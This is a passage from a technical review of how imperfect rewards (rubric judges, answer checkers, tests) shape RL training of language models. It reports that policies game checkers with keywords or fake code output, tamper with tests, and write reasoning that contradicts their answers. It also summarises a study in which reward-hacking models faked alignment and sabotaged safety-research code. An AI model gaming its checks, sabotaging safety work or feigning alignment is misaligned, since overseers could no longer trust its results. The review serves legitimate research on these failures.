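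Without dropout, the medical scores of the 8-billion-parameter policy rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's score continued up to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A judge that was always too harsh by the same amount could not produce this pattern, since its score would still rise and fall with quality. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, with the last stretch averaged over steps 400 to 600:

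| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With dropout, scores late in training were as much as 7 points higher in science and, with a smaller policy, 3 points higher in medicine. Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Even with half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a better model than continuing with dropout.

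It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training judge's score does not show when to do so. The stronger judge's score does, but that judge costs about 20 times as much per token. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap narrows as training succeeds. With the weak judge, it stopped narrowing always within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Because the method treats answers written to the rubric as the ideal, it can detect a failing judge but not an incomplete rubric.

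The training logs are another source of evidence. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that compares early and late responses, looks for a feature that has spread, and searches for the step at which that feature began to raise the reward. The agent had access to the reward but not to the hidden bonus. It found the problem in all six affected runs, and its best version estimated the starting step with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the problem in three of the six runs. A single flattering or formulaic answer looks harmless unless it is compared with earlier ones.

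### Why cheap judges can still give good results

Plesner and colleagues got more encouraging results. They screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to train policies on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with expert criteria. Three frontier models then graded the trained policies. Policies trained with the cheap open model Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average 1.0 point below those trained with the best judge tested, and those trained with an even cheaper judge averaged 2.7 points below.

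Some losses were larger than the averages suggest. On one HealthBench test, the cheaper choice fell 6.2 points short and delivered less than half of the available improvement. The researchers also picked Gemma after seeing how well its policies had done, which biases the first figure in its favor. Training with very weak judges did harm. LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the frontier models, left the smallest policy (1.7 billion parameters) well below its score before training.

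A judge's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict its value in training. Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge worsened a policy that started from the same model, even though this judge agreed with the frontier models on the hard HealthBench questions about as well as Gemma 4 26B did. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a judge's errors depends on whether the policy tends to produce the responses the judge gets wrong. This may explain the failure, because a model may be especially likely to produce responses that it also overrates. Self-judging does not always fail. Motwani and colleagues improved stories with a frozen copy of the policy as the judge, though that judge compared stories instead of checking them against a list.

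These results are compatible with the evidence of reward hacking, partly because a cheap judge can be strong. Plesner and colleagues selected 12 models, both inexpensive and expensive, which included GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but not GPT-4o-mini.

The runs also differed in length. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps of 120 prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 130 prompts per step, going by the size of their dataset, and continued for 475 steps. The HealthBench scores of their two medical policies show what the difference could hide:

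| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 1.0 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 | 3.4 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 | 3.9 |

At step 100, the policy trained with the strong judge scored about a point higher than the one trained with the weak judge, in line with Plesner and colleagues' averages. The weak judge's policy began to fall further behind only after step 200. Even then, anyone looking only at these scores would conclude that both judges had worked fairly well.

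The most important difference between the studies is how they measured success. Plesner and colleagues scored finished policies with the same kind of rubric they had trained on. Their frontier judges could catch a training judge's mistakes in applying the criteria, but they too had no basis for deducting marks for faults the criteria did not mention. In Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench run with the strong judge, the rubric score rose from 21% to 31% during training, while the panel's overall rating of the same answers, made without the rubric, fell from 4.64 to 4.41 out of 7. This run would have been a clear success by Plesner and colleagues' measure, and they acknowledge that they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking.

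A cheap judge can therefore apply a rubric well enough even when the rubric isn't good enough to train on. HealthBench is a fairly favorable case, since physicians wrote its criteria and 22.5% of the weight concerns faults to avoid. Written criteria capture less of what readers value in fiction or humor, so a rising rubric score is probably weaker evidence of quality there. Removing the rubric from the judge's prompt is also a weaker safeguard for prose, because frontier judges often rate AI-written text above good human writing. The more dependable check is to have skilled readers compare the policy's writing from before and after training without seeing the criteria.

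## How correctness checks fail under training

A correctness check is also a proxy. A mathematics verifier checks only the final answer, though developers want sound reasoning too. A test suite runs a program on a few inputs, though the program should work on every input. The check can also give the wrong result for what it does measure.

### Right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

An answer checker has to recognize that 1/e² − 1/6 and (6 − e²)/(6e²) are the same number, and simple programs often fail to. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. The rejection rate also depends heavily on the checker's settings. When four configurations of common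 checkers were given the same correct answers written in different ways, they accepted between 54% and 95% of them.

Software tests usually err by accepting faulty programs, because a faulty program can pass every case the test's author thought of. When researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by as much as 29%.

Two rates describe a verifier's errors. The false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of right answers it rejects, and the false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A right answer therefore earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is the signal left for training:

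$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+$$

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$, which is 1 minus the two error rates, was about 0.90. A language model acting as the verifier had corresponding error rates of 16.2% and 33.6%, so its $J$ was about 0.50. If the errors are random, theory predicts that training slows as $J$ shrinks, doesn't improve the policy when $J$ is zero, and makes it worse when $J$ is negative. False positives do somewhat more damage than the formula implies. In one coding experiment with $J$ at 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

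A policy can still learn well when many of its rewards are randomly wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they inverted the results for whole groups of responses to the same problem, each with a fixed probability. Without corruption, the model passed 89% of tests on held-out problems late in training. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered this by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. With so few runs, the true loss at 20% could be as large as three points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

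The result depends on corrupting whole groups. When the researchers instead inverted the results of individual responses, at a rate of only 10%, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. GRPO's arithmetic may explain why. If all eight responses to a problem are correct, inverting the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from it. If only one of the eight is marked wrong, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update strongly lowers its probability.

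Some models also tolerate more reward errors than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when rewards were inverted on 30% of the questions.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real checkers make the same mistake every time they grade the same kind of answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such mistakes to an otherwise perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then used it to train small Qwen and OLMo models.

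Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy dropped that format and eventually scored about as well as a policy trained with a perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

False positives were more dangerous. In one version, the checker accepted any response that contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy's accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. The policy put the word at the start of otherwise ordinary solutions, and once nearly every response earned the reward, it had nothing left to learn from. When the keyword was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the policy began to write Python-like code that it had no way to run and made up the output.

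The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. It could be very low before a collapse because few early responses contained the keyword. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the starting policy used the keyword and how much reward it gained by doing so. Lyu and colleagues use nearly the same two quantities in their forecast for language-model judges.

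### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training sometimes improves a model's mathematics even when the reward contains no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | A response earned 1 if | Gain in points |
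|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matched the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matched the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | it matched a wrong answer the starting model favored | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it put something in the answer box | 13.8 |

With the Qwen model, rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But with Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards mostly had no effect or did harm. Even the Qwen model gained little from the substitute rewards on a 2025 exam written after its training data ended, with score changes between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

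Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already tended to write code when solving problems. Before training, 65% of its solutions included Python, though it could not run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Shao and colleagues got much of the gain without training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by more than 21 points.

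Researchers disagree about how a random reward can strengthen a habit. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to the limit on step size that GRPO shares with PPO. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60% in one round, but only from 1% to 1.2%, so random updates favor what the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the same Qwen model often improved more without the limit.

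Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a benchmark released later. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones.

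Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because later work found gains on new problems in another model family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on synthetic arithmetic. At the end of its main pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. The next stage of pretraining used more selective and task-focused data. At its first checkpoint, the model solved 13.5% of the problems before the reward training, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs with random rewards reached 59% or more and accounted for most of that gain. Across the twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain at the first.

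In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. When random rewards work, they apparently do so by making a model use an ability it already has. At the earlier checkpoint, random rewards did almost nothing, so their effect cannot explain the large gains from correct rewards there.

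A higher score after RLVR shows that the model learned from the check only if a run with random rewards fails to produce the same gain. This doubt applies to most studies, because 44 of the 46 in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Right answers with reasoning that does no work

The reasoning a model writes before its answer may not be how it reached the answer, although many people assume it is. RLVR rewards only the answer, so training does not directly encourage a connection between the two. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this connection in two ways.

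The first measure, causal importance, cuts the reasoning off after each token and checks how likely the model already is to give its final answer. With $T$ tokens of reasoning, $p_k$ for that probability after $k$ tokens, and JS for a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, the score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason. The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. If the two results match, the reasoning is clear enough to understand without the question.

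Training Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and short algorithms, improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

To test whether the weak reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues retrained the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended low, it did about as well without reasoning, and on average slightly better. Where either measure had ended high, it scored 18 points higher with reasoning. Much of the decline may therefore come from tasks that a small model can learn to do in one step, such as rotating a grid of numbers. This is less alarming than a model solving hard problems in ways its reasoning doesn't show, but the reasoning would still mislead anyone who reads it to audit the model.

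A response can earn full reward even when its reasoning contradicts its answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a response that derives −11 but puts 10 in the answer box and earns the full reward because 10 is correct. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLVR on questions about images raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%. The share of answers that were correct and that a judge model found consistent with their reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. By this measure, correct answers with inconsistent reasoning account for nearly all of the net gain in accuracy.

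Both teams found remedies. For eight of the tasks where reasoning had collapsed, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Sufficiency ended near 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples, and accuracy also rose. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. Jia, Zhang and Jiang had a language model rank the correct responses to each question by the quality of their reasoning, which raised the consistent score to 54.7%. This brings a judge back into the reward, but it ranks only answers that have already passed an exact check.

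### Programs that pass the tests without solving the problem

In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker searched for repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried. Weak tests do not always harm training, however. On a set of simple Python problems, gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But accuracy on better tests barely changed and the inflation did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy evidently did not learn to exploit the gaps.

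Other policies do learn to pass the check without doing the intended task. On a logic benchmark, models were supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only their classifications of individual cases. One model trained with RLVR listed the classifications instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The worst outcomes come when a policy can tamper with the check. In one such experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

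Learning to cheat on coding tests can also affect a model's behavior outside coding. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on tests of general conduct unrelated to coding tests. It cooperated with malicious requests, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

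Nobody had rewarded any of this. According to the researchers, the model had learned from human writing that cheating goes together with other bad behavior, so training that strengthened cheating also strengthened the rest.

The researchers tested several mitigations. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem. Safety training on a wider variety of situations worked better, as did preventing the cheating. The researchers also tried telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable in this setting, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in nearly every attempt, but its broader misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

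This last result supports their explanation. The rewarded acts were the same with and without the permission, so the difference must come from what the acts implied about the kind of agent the model was. This means a developer can't prevent a correctness reward from affecting a model's moral behavior by using it only on code. A policy that earns rewards by cheating on tests can become less honest elsewhere, even though the tests don't measure honesty.

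The study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model how to cheat, so a developer with sounder tests might not see the effect.

### How the errors of the two rewards compare

The errors of both rewards differ in whether they are random, whether training makes them worse, and whether anyone can repair them:

| Source of error | Kind | As the policy improves | Repair |
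|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' slips | Mostly random | Stays about the same | Collect more comparisons |
| Annotators' shared tastes | Systematic | Policy moves toward them | Choose different annotators |
| Reward model on unfamiliar text | Systematic | Grows | Collect comparisons of new responses, or stop early |
| Rubric that omits a fault | Systematic | Often grows | Add criteria, though the list is never complete |
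| Answer checker that rejects valid formats | Systematic | Often shrinks, as the policy adopts accepted formats | Fix the program |
| Tests with gaps | Systematic | Grows if the policy finds the gaps | Add tests |
| Tests the policy can alter | Systematic | Can grow suddenly | Isolate the tests |
| Reasoning that the check ignores | Systematic | Grows on some tasks | Reward the reasoning as well |

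Random errors are the least serious problem for either kind of reward, and they are more common in preference data than in correctness checks. Correctness checks make mostly systematic errors, but many of these are rejections of correct answers, which a policy can learn to avoid.

The larger advantage of a check is that people can prove it wrong. If a program marks 1/2 wrong because the expected answer is 0.5, anyone can show the mistake, and correcting the program fixes it in every later run. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, having a small model review the answers that a rule had rejected raised accuracy by nearly three points and made each step take 6% longer. In another, securing the graders for tasks that involve using software tools cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing real success. But repairs can also introduce errors, as when language models wrote new tests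 to close gaps in coding tasks and 62% of those tests wrongly rejected the correct solution.

No such proof is available when a reward model overrates a dull story. Someone has to read the story and disagree. That correction is one more judgment, and the reward model may generalize badly from it.

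## Whether gains spread to other tasks that have right answers

The case for training on checkable tasks depends on whether the gains carry over to tasks outside the training set. Transfer is easiest to measure between tasks with right answers, because nobody has to judge quality. For example, researchers can train a model on mathematics and test it on code, science or logic.

### Training on mathematics alone

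Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, audited more than 20 released models that developers had trained to reason. They sorted their tests into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science and code), and what they call non-reasoning tasks (such as questions about a passage). For each group $g$, they averaged the model's relative gains over its starting model. With $n$ for the number of tests in the group, $R_b$ for the model's score on test $b$ and $R_b^0$ for the starting model's score, the average is

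$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\left(\frac{R_b}{R_b^0}-1\right)$$

Their transfer index compares this average with the one for mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 50 means that the relative gain in that group was half as large as in mathematics. A negative index means that the model improved at mathematics but got worse at the other tasks.

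On the non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models with published values had a negative index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. But all six RL models started as base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions, so their scores on these tests had further to fall.

Huan and colleagues removed that difference in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In the RL run, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. In the SFT run, they trained the model to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

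| Test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
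| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (recognizing false content) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two models ended up close in mathematics. The RL model also improved on every other test, while the SFT model got worse at programming and at all four non-reasoning tasks (the last four rows). The paper overstates the RL model's lead on other reasoning. It prints an average of 60.0 for the RL model, which would put it about 15 points above the SFT model, but the model's four scores on those tests average 51.0, a lead of about 6 points.

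The "non-reasoning" tests also have right answers, and Huan and colleagues scored them all by accuracy. For example, one IFEval request is for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, and IFEval checks for the brackets but not whether the email is tactful. These results therefore provide no evidence about taste.

### How much of the gain is answer format

Some of the starting scores are too low to reflect what the model knew. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test, which is worse than guessing. It was probably giving many answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Huan and colleagues also tested a second SFT model, trained on short solutions. It gained less than 5 points on average in mathematics, compared with the RL model's 26, but its ACPBench score rose to 69.3%, slightly above the RL model's. Learning to answer in the expected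 form would explain this better than learning to reason.

The transfer index magnifies such jumps because it uses relative gains. ACPBench alone accounts for 87% of the RL model's relative gain on other reasoning, and CoQA, which started at 10.0%, accounts for 88% of its gain on non-reasoning tasks. Recalculating the index without these two tests changes the picture:

| Transfer index | RL | SFT |
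|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning | 84 | 86 |
| Other reasoning, without ACPBench | 15 | −1 |
| Non-reasoning | 29 | −41 |
| Non-reasoning, without CoQA | 5 | −37 |

(The paper prints 80 and 69 for the first row, but these do not follow from its scores and formula.) The index also becomes very large when the gain in mathematics is small. The second SFT model has by far the highest index of the three on other reasoning, 742, because it improved so little at mathematics.

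The RL model's transfer is therefore much smaller than the index suggests, but it is probably real. Its science score rose by 15 points and its programming score by 11, and the base model's scores on both tests show that it could already give readable answers. But the RL model's score for following exact instructions rose by less than a point.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) gives an idea of how much answer format can affect scores. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to find counterexamples, which a program checked. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems where the base model already formatted its answers correctly, the score rose from 83% to 88%. GSM8K leaves less room for improvement, but its 5-point gain is still a better guide to the improvement in reasoning than the 52-point gain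 on MATH-500.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes the difference

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between their models to how much each method changes the base model. On the resignation email, 14 of the RL model's tokens had a different rank in the base model's predictions, compared with 158 of the SFT model's. Many of those 158 were the word "Wait", carried over from long mathematical solutions.

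Later work complicates this explanation. Bai, Sun and colleagues examined the same models in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) and found that both methods had changed about 98% of the parameters, by similar amounts. The RL model kept a more even mix of skills, such as calculating and recalling facts, though its gains outside mathematics were limited. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model retained its earlier skills better than an SFT model, even though its outputs had drifted further from those of the original model.

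The comparison may also have been unfair to the SFT model. Both runs went through the 47,000 problems about one and a half times, which gave the SFT model about 70,000 worked solutions to learn from. The RL run sampled 16 answers each time it reached a problem, so it learned from more than 1.1 million responses.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, they too found little transfer. After eight passes, LiveCodeBench had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3%. Several scores fell early in training before recovering, so a short run could end when they were at their lowest. With lower-quality solutions, LiveCodeBench fell to 20.4%. The longer training also made the models more likely to reason their way into answering harmful requests.

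(Ren and colleagues' starting score on LiveCodeBench is 8 points higher than Huan and colleagues', for the same model and version of the test. Differences in test settings can be nearly as large as the effects in question, so only comparisons within a study are safe.)

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the amount of data instead. With one correct solution per problem, SFT on mathematics improved general reasoning less than RL did. With about 138,000 responses, as many as RL had used, SFT matched RL. Most of those responses had wrong final answers, though they may still have contained useful steps. SFT on a mixture of sources did better than RL, but 90% of that mixture came from the RL-trained model. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what RL produces, but leaves open whether SFT can replace RL.

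A theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests why the source matters. In its simplified setting, RL strengthens every successful strategy the base model already has, while SFT strengthens only those in the examples. So SFT should transfer well when the examples are varied and resemble the model's own way of working. In the paper's experiments, a Gemma model that imitated a Qwen model forgot far more than another Qwen model that did the same.

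### Which domains gain from training on others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) kept the method fixed and varied the training domain in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built a dataset called Guru with six domains and trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from each. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training examples came from another domain, but improved little at logic, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables without examples from those domains.

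Three 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained on mathematics or science scored 1% or less on logic-grid puzzles, in which a solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model of the same size trained on all of Guru scored 39%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 examples per domain. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added on each kind of test:

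| Training data | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic problems were all of one type, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Training on them raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little to raise logic scores.

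Much of the apparent transfer in the science column may again come from the model learning the answer format. The test has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, but the model started at 8% to 11% and reached 19.6% after mathematics training. Only science training took it far above 25%.

### The explanation from pretraining

Cheng and colleagues propose that transfer depends on a model's pretraining data. Web text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so the base model already has abilities in these domains, and almost any reasoning practice can bring them out. Web text contains far fewer logic grids, so the model has to learn to solve them. Yang and colleagues offer the same hypothesis.

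Training on other tasks may raise a model's mathematics scores without teaching it mathematics. Liar puzzles contain no algebra, so they are unlikely to have taught the model enough mathematics to explain its 24-point gain. In Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues' *Reasoning Gym* (2025), practice on games raised a small model's algebra score from 24% to 46%, though the model learned little about the games. Yin and colleagues found that training on chat prompts scored by a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. Random rewards can have a similar effect on Qwen models, so a higher mathematics score after logic training doesn't show that the model learned any mathematics from logic.

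Cheng and colleagues also compared how many problems trained and untrained models solved when given many attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, so training had mainly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. On the logic grids, the trained model solved puzzles that the untrained one did not solve even with many attempts.

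The explanation is still a hypothesis. Neither team measured how much of each domain was in the Qwen models' pretraining data, and difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other domains readily improved scores on easy mathematics and programming tests but improved scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench much less, even though these belong to the same well-covered domains. Researchers could test the explanation directly by pretraining otherwise identical models on more or fewer logic puzzles and comparing how well mathematics training transfers.

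### When training in one domain harms another

Transfer can also be negative. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reported that it got better at puzzles, from 9.1% to 24.1% on average, and worse at code, from 67.5% to 60.6%. Its score rose by 12 points on one of the two code tests and fell by 26 on the other. Most of the puzzle gain came from logic grids, while the gain on liar puzzles was 9 points. On logic grids, the base model scored 0.3%, the mathematics-trained model 21%, a code-trained model 31%, and the instruction-tuned version 31.5% with no further training. This again looks like a base model learning to present its answers.

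Scores on other tasks fell most when the training was narrow. When Li and colleagues trained the base model only on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the model's average score on code fell to 29.6%. Adding ordinary mathematics problems to the training brought it back up to 64.2%. Training on code lowered the base model's mathematics scores, partly because its answers took on a rigid form that the scoring program couldn't read. The instruction-tuned model didn't have this problem, and code training improved most of its other scores.

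Training on harder problems can also reduce transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that training on difficult mathematics instead of a mix raised the 2024 AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

The order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues' model scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science when it trained on mathematics before science. In the reverse order, it scored 78% and 25%, the latter about the level of guessing. With mathematics, science and logic, the six possible orders gave averages from 56% to 70%, while mixing all three from the start gave 72%. Mixing is therefore the safer choice, though the best sequence scored slightly higher in mathematics.

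Gains may spread less easily for agents. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that models trained by RL to act in simulated environments, such as an online shop, got steadily worse in environments they had not trained in. Fine-tuning on examples before RL reduced the decline in environments the examples covered, but made forgetting worse in the others.

### General strategies and the skill to carry them out

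In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) studied what carries over. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the code of a function that transforms strings of digits, along with an output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. The model could work backward through the function step by step, or guess whole strings and test them.

RLVR taught the model to work backward on 85% of problems like those in training, and it got about 90% right. But the model didn't learn to use this strategy more widely. It often went back to guessing on harder problems with longer strings or more answers to find, and its accuracy was 6% on functions that changed the length of the string.

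Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that had only one possible input. These problems were less like the harder tests, but the new model worked backward almost twice as often and did much better on those tests. When a problem has only one solution, working backward has a clearer advantage over guessing, so training reinforces it more strongly.

This training included no mathematics for either trained model. Across six mathematics tests, the original model averaged 35.1%, the model trained only on problems with several solutions 35.9%, and the model trained on the mixture 39.8%. Pang and Wang read the solutions on which the two trained models differed and found that the model trained on the mixture was better at keeping track of a problem's structure, while the other was more reliable at long mechanical steps such as polynomial division. They conclude that a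 general strategy can transfer, but that carrying it out in a new domain still takes training in that domain.

This would explain why training on mathematics helps so little with logic grids, but the evidence is weak. Most of the 4.7-point gain comes from three small exams. On one of them, the 2025 AIME, the rise from 3.3% to 10.0% is only two more correct answers out of 30.

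## Whether gains spread between checkable tasks and open-ended work

Training on mathematics can raise a model's scores on code and science tasks, which also have right answers. It is unclear whether it makes the model better at writing and giving advice, or whether training on conversation makes it better at mathematics. The most informative test of both questions is the experiment by Yin and colleagues, who varied the training prompts and the reward separately.

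### Mathematics training and chat training compared

The table gives scores in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base before training and after two of the main runs. The AIME figure averages the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are the tests of open-ended requests.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
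| Mathematics, with a verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved MATH500 scores nearly as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics and the reward model used no reference answers. Chat training also raised the score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, from 58.5% to 82.3%, about as much as mathematics training did. Mathematics training improved conversation too, but much less than chat training did.

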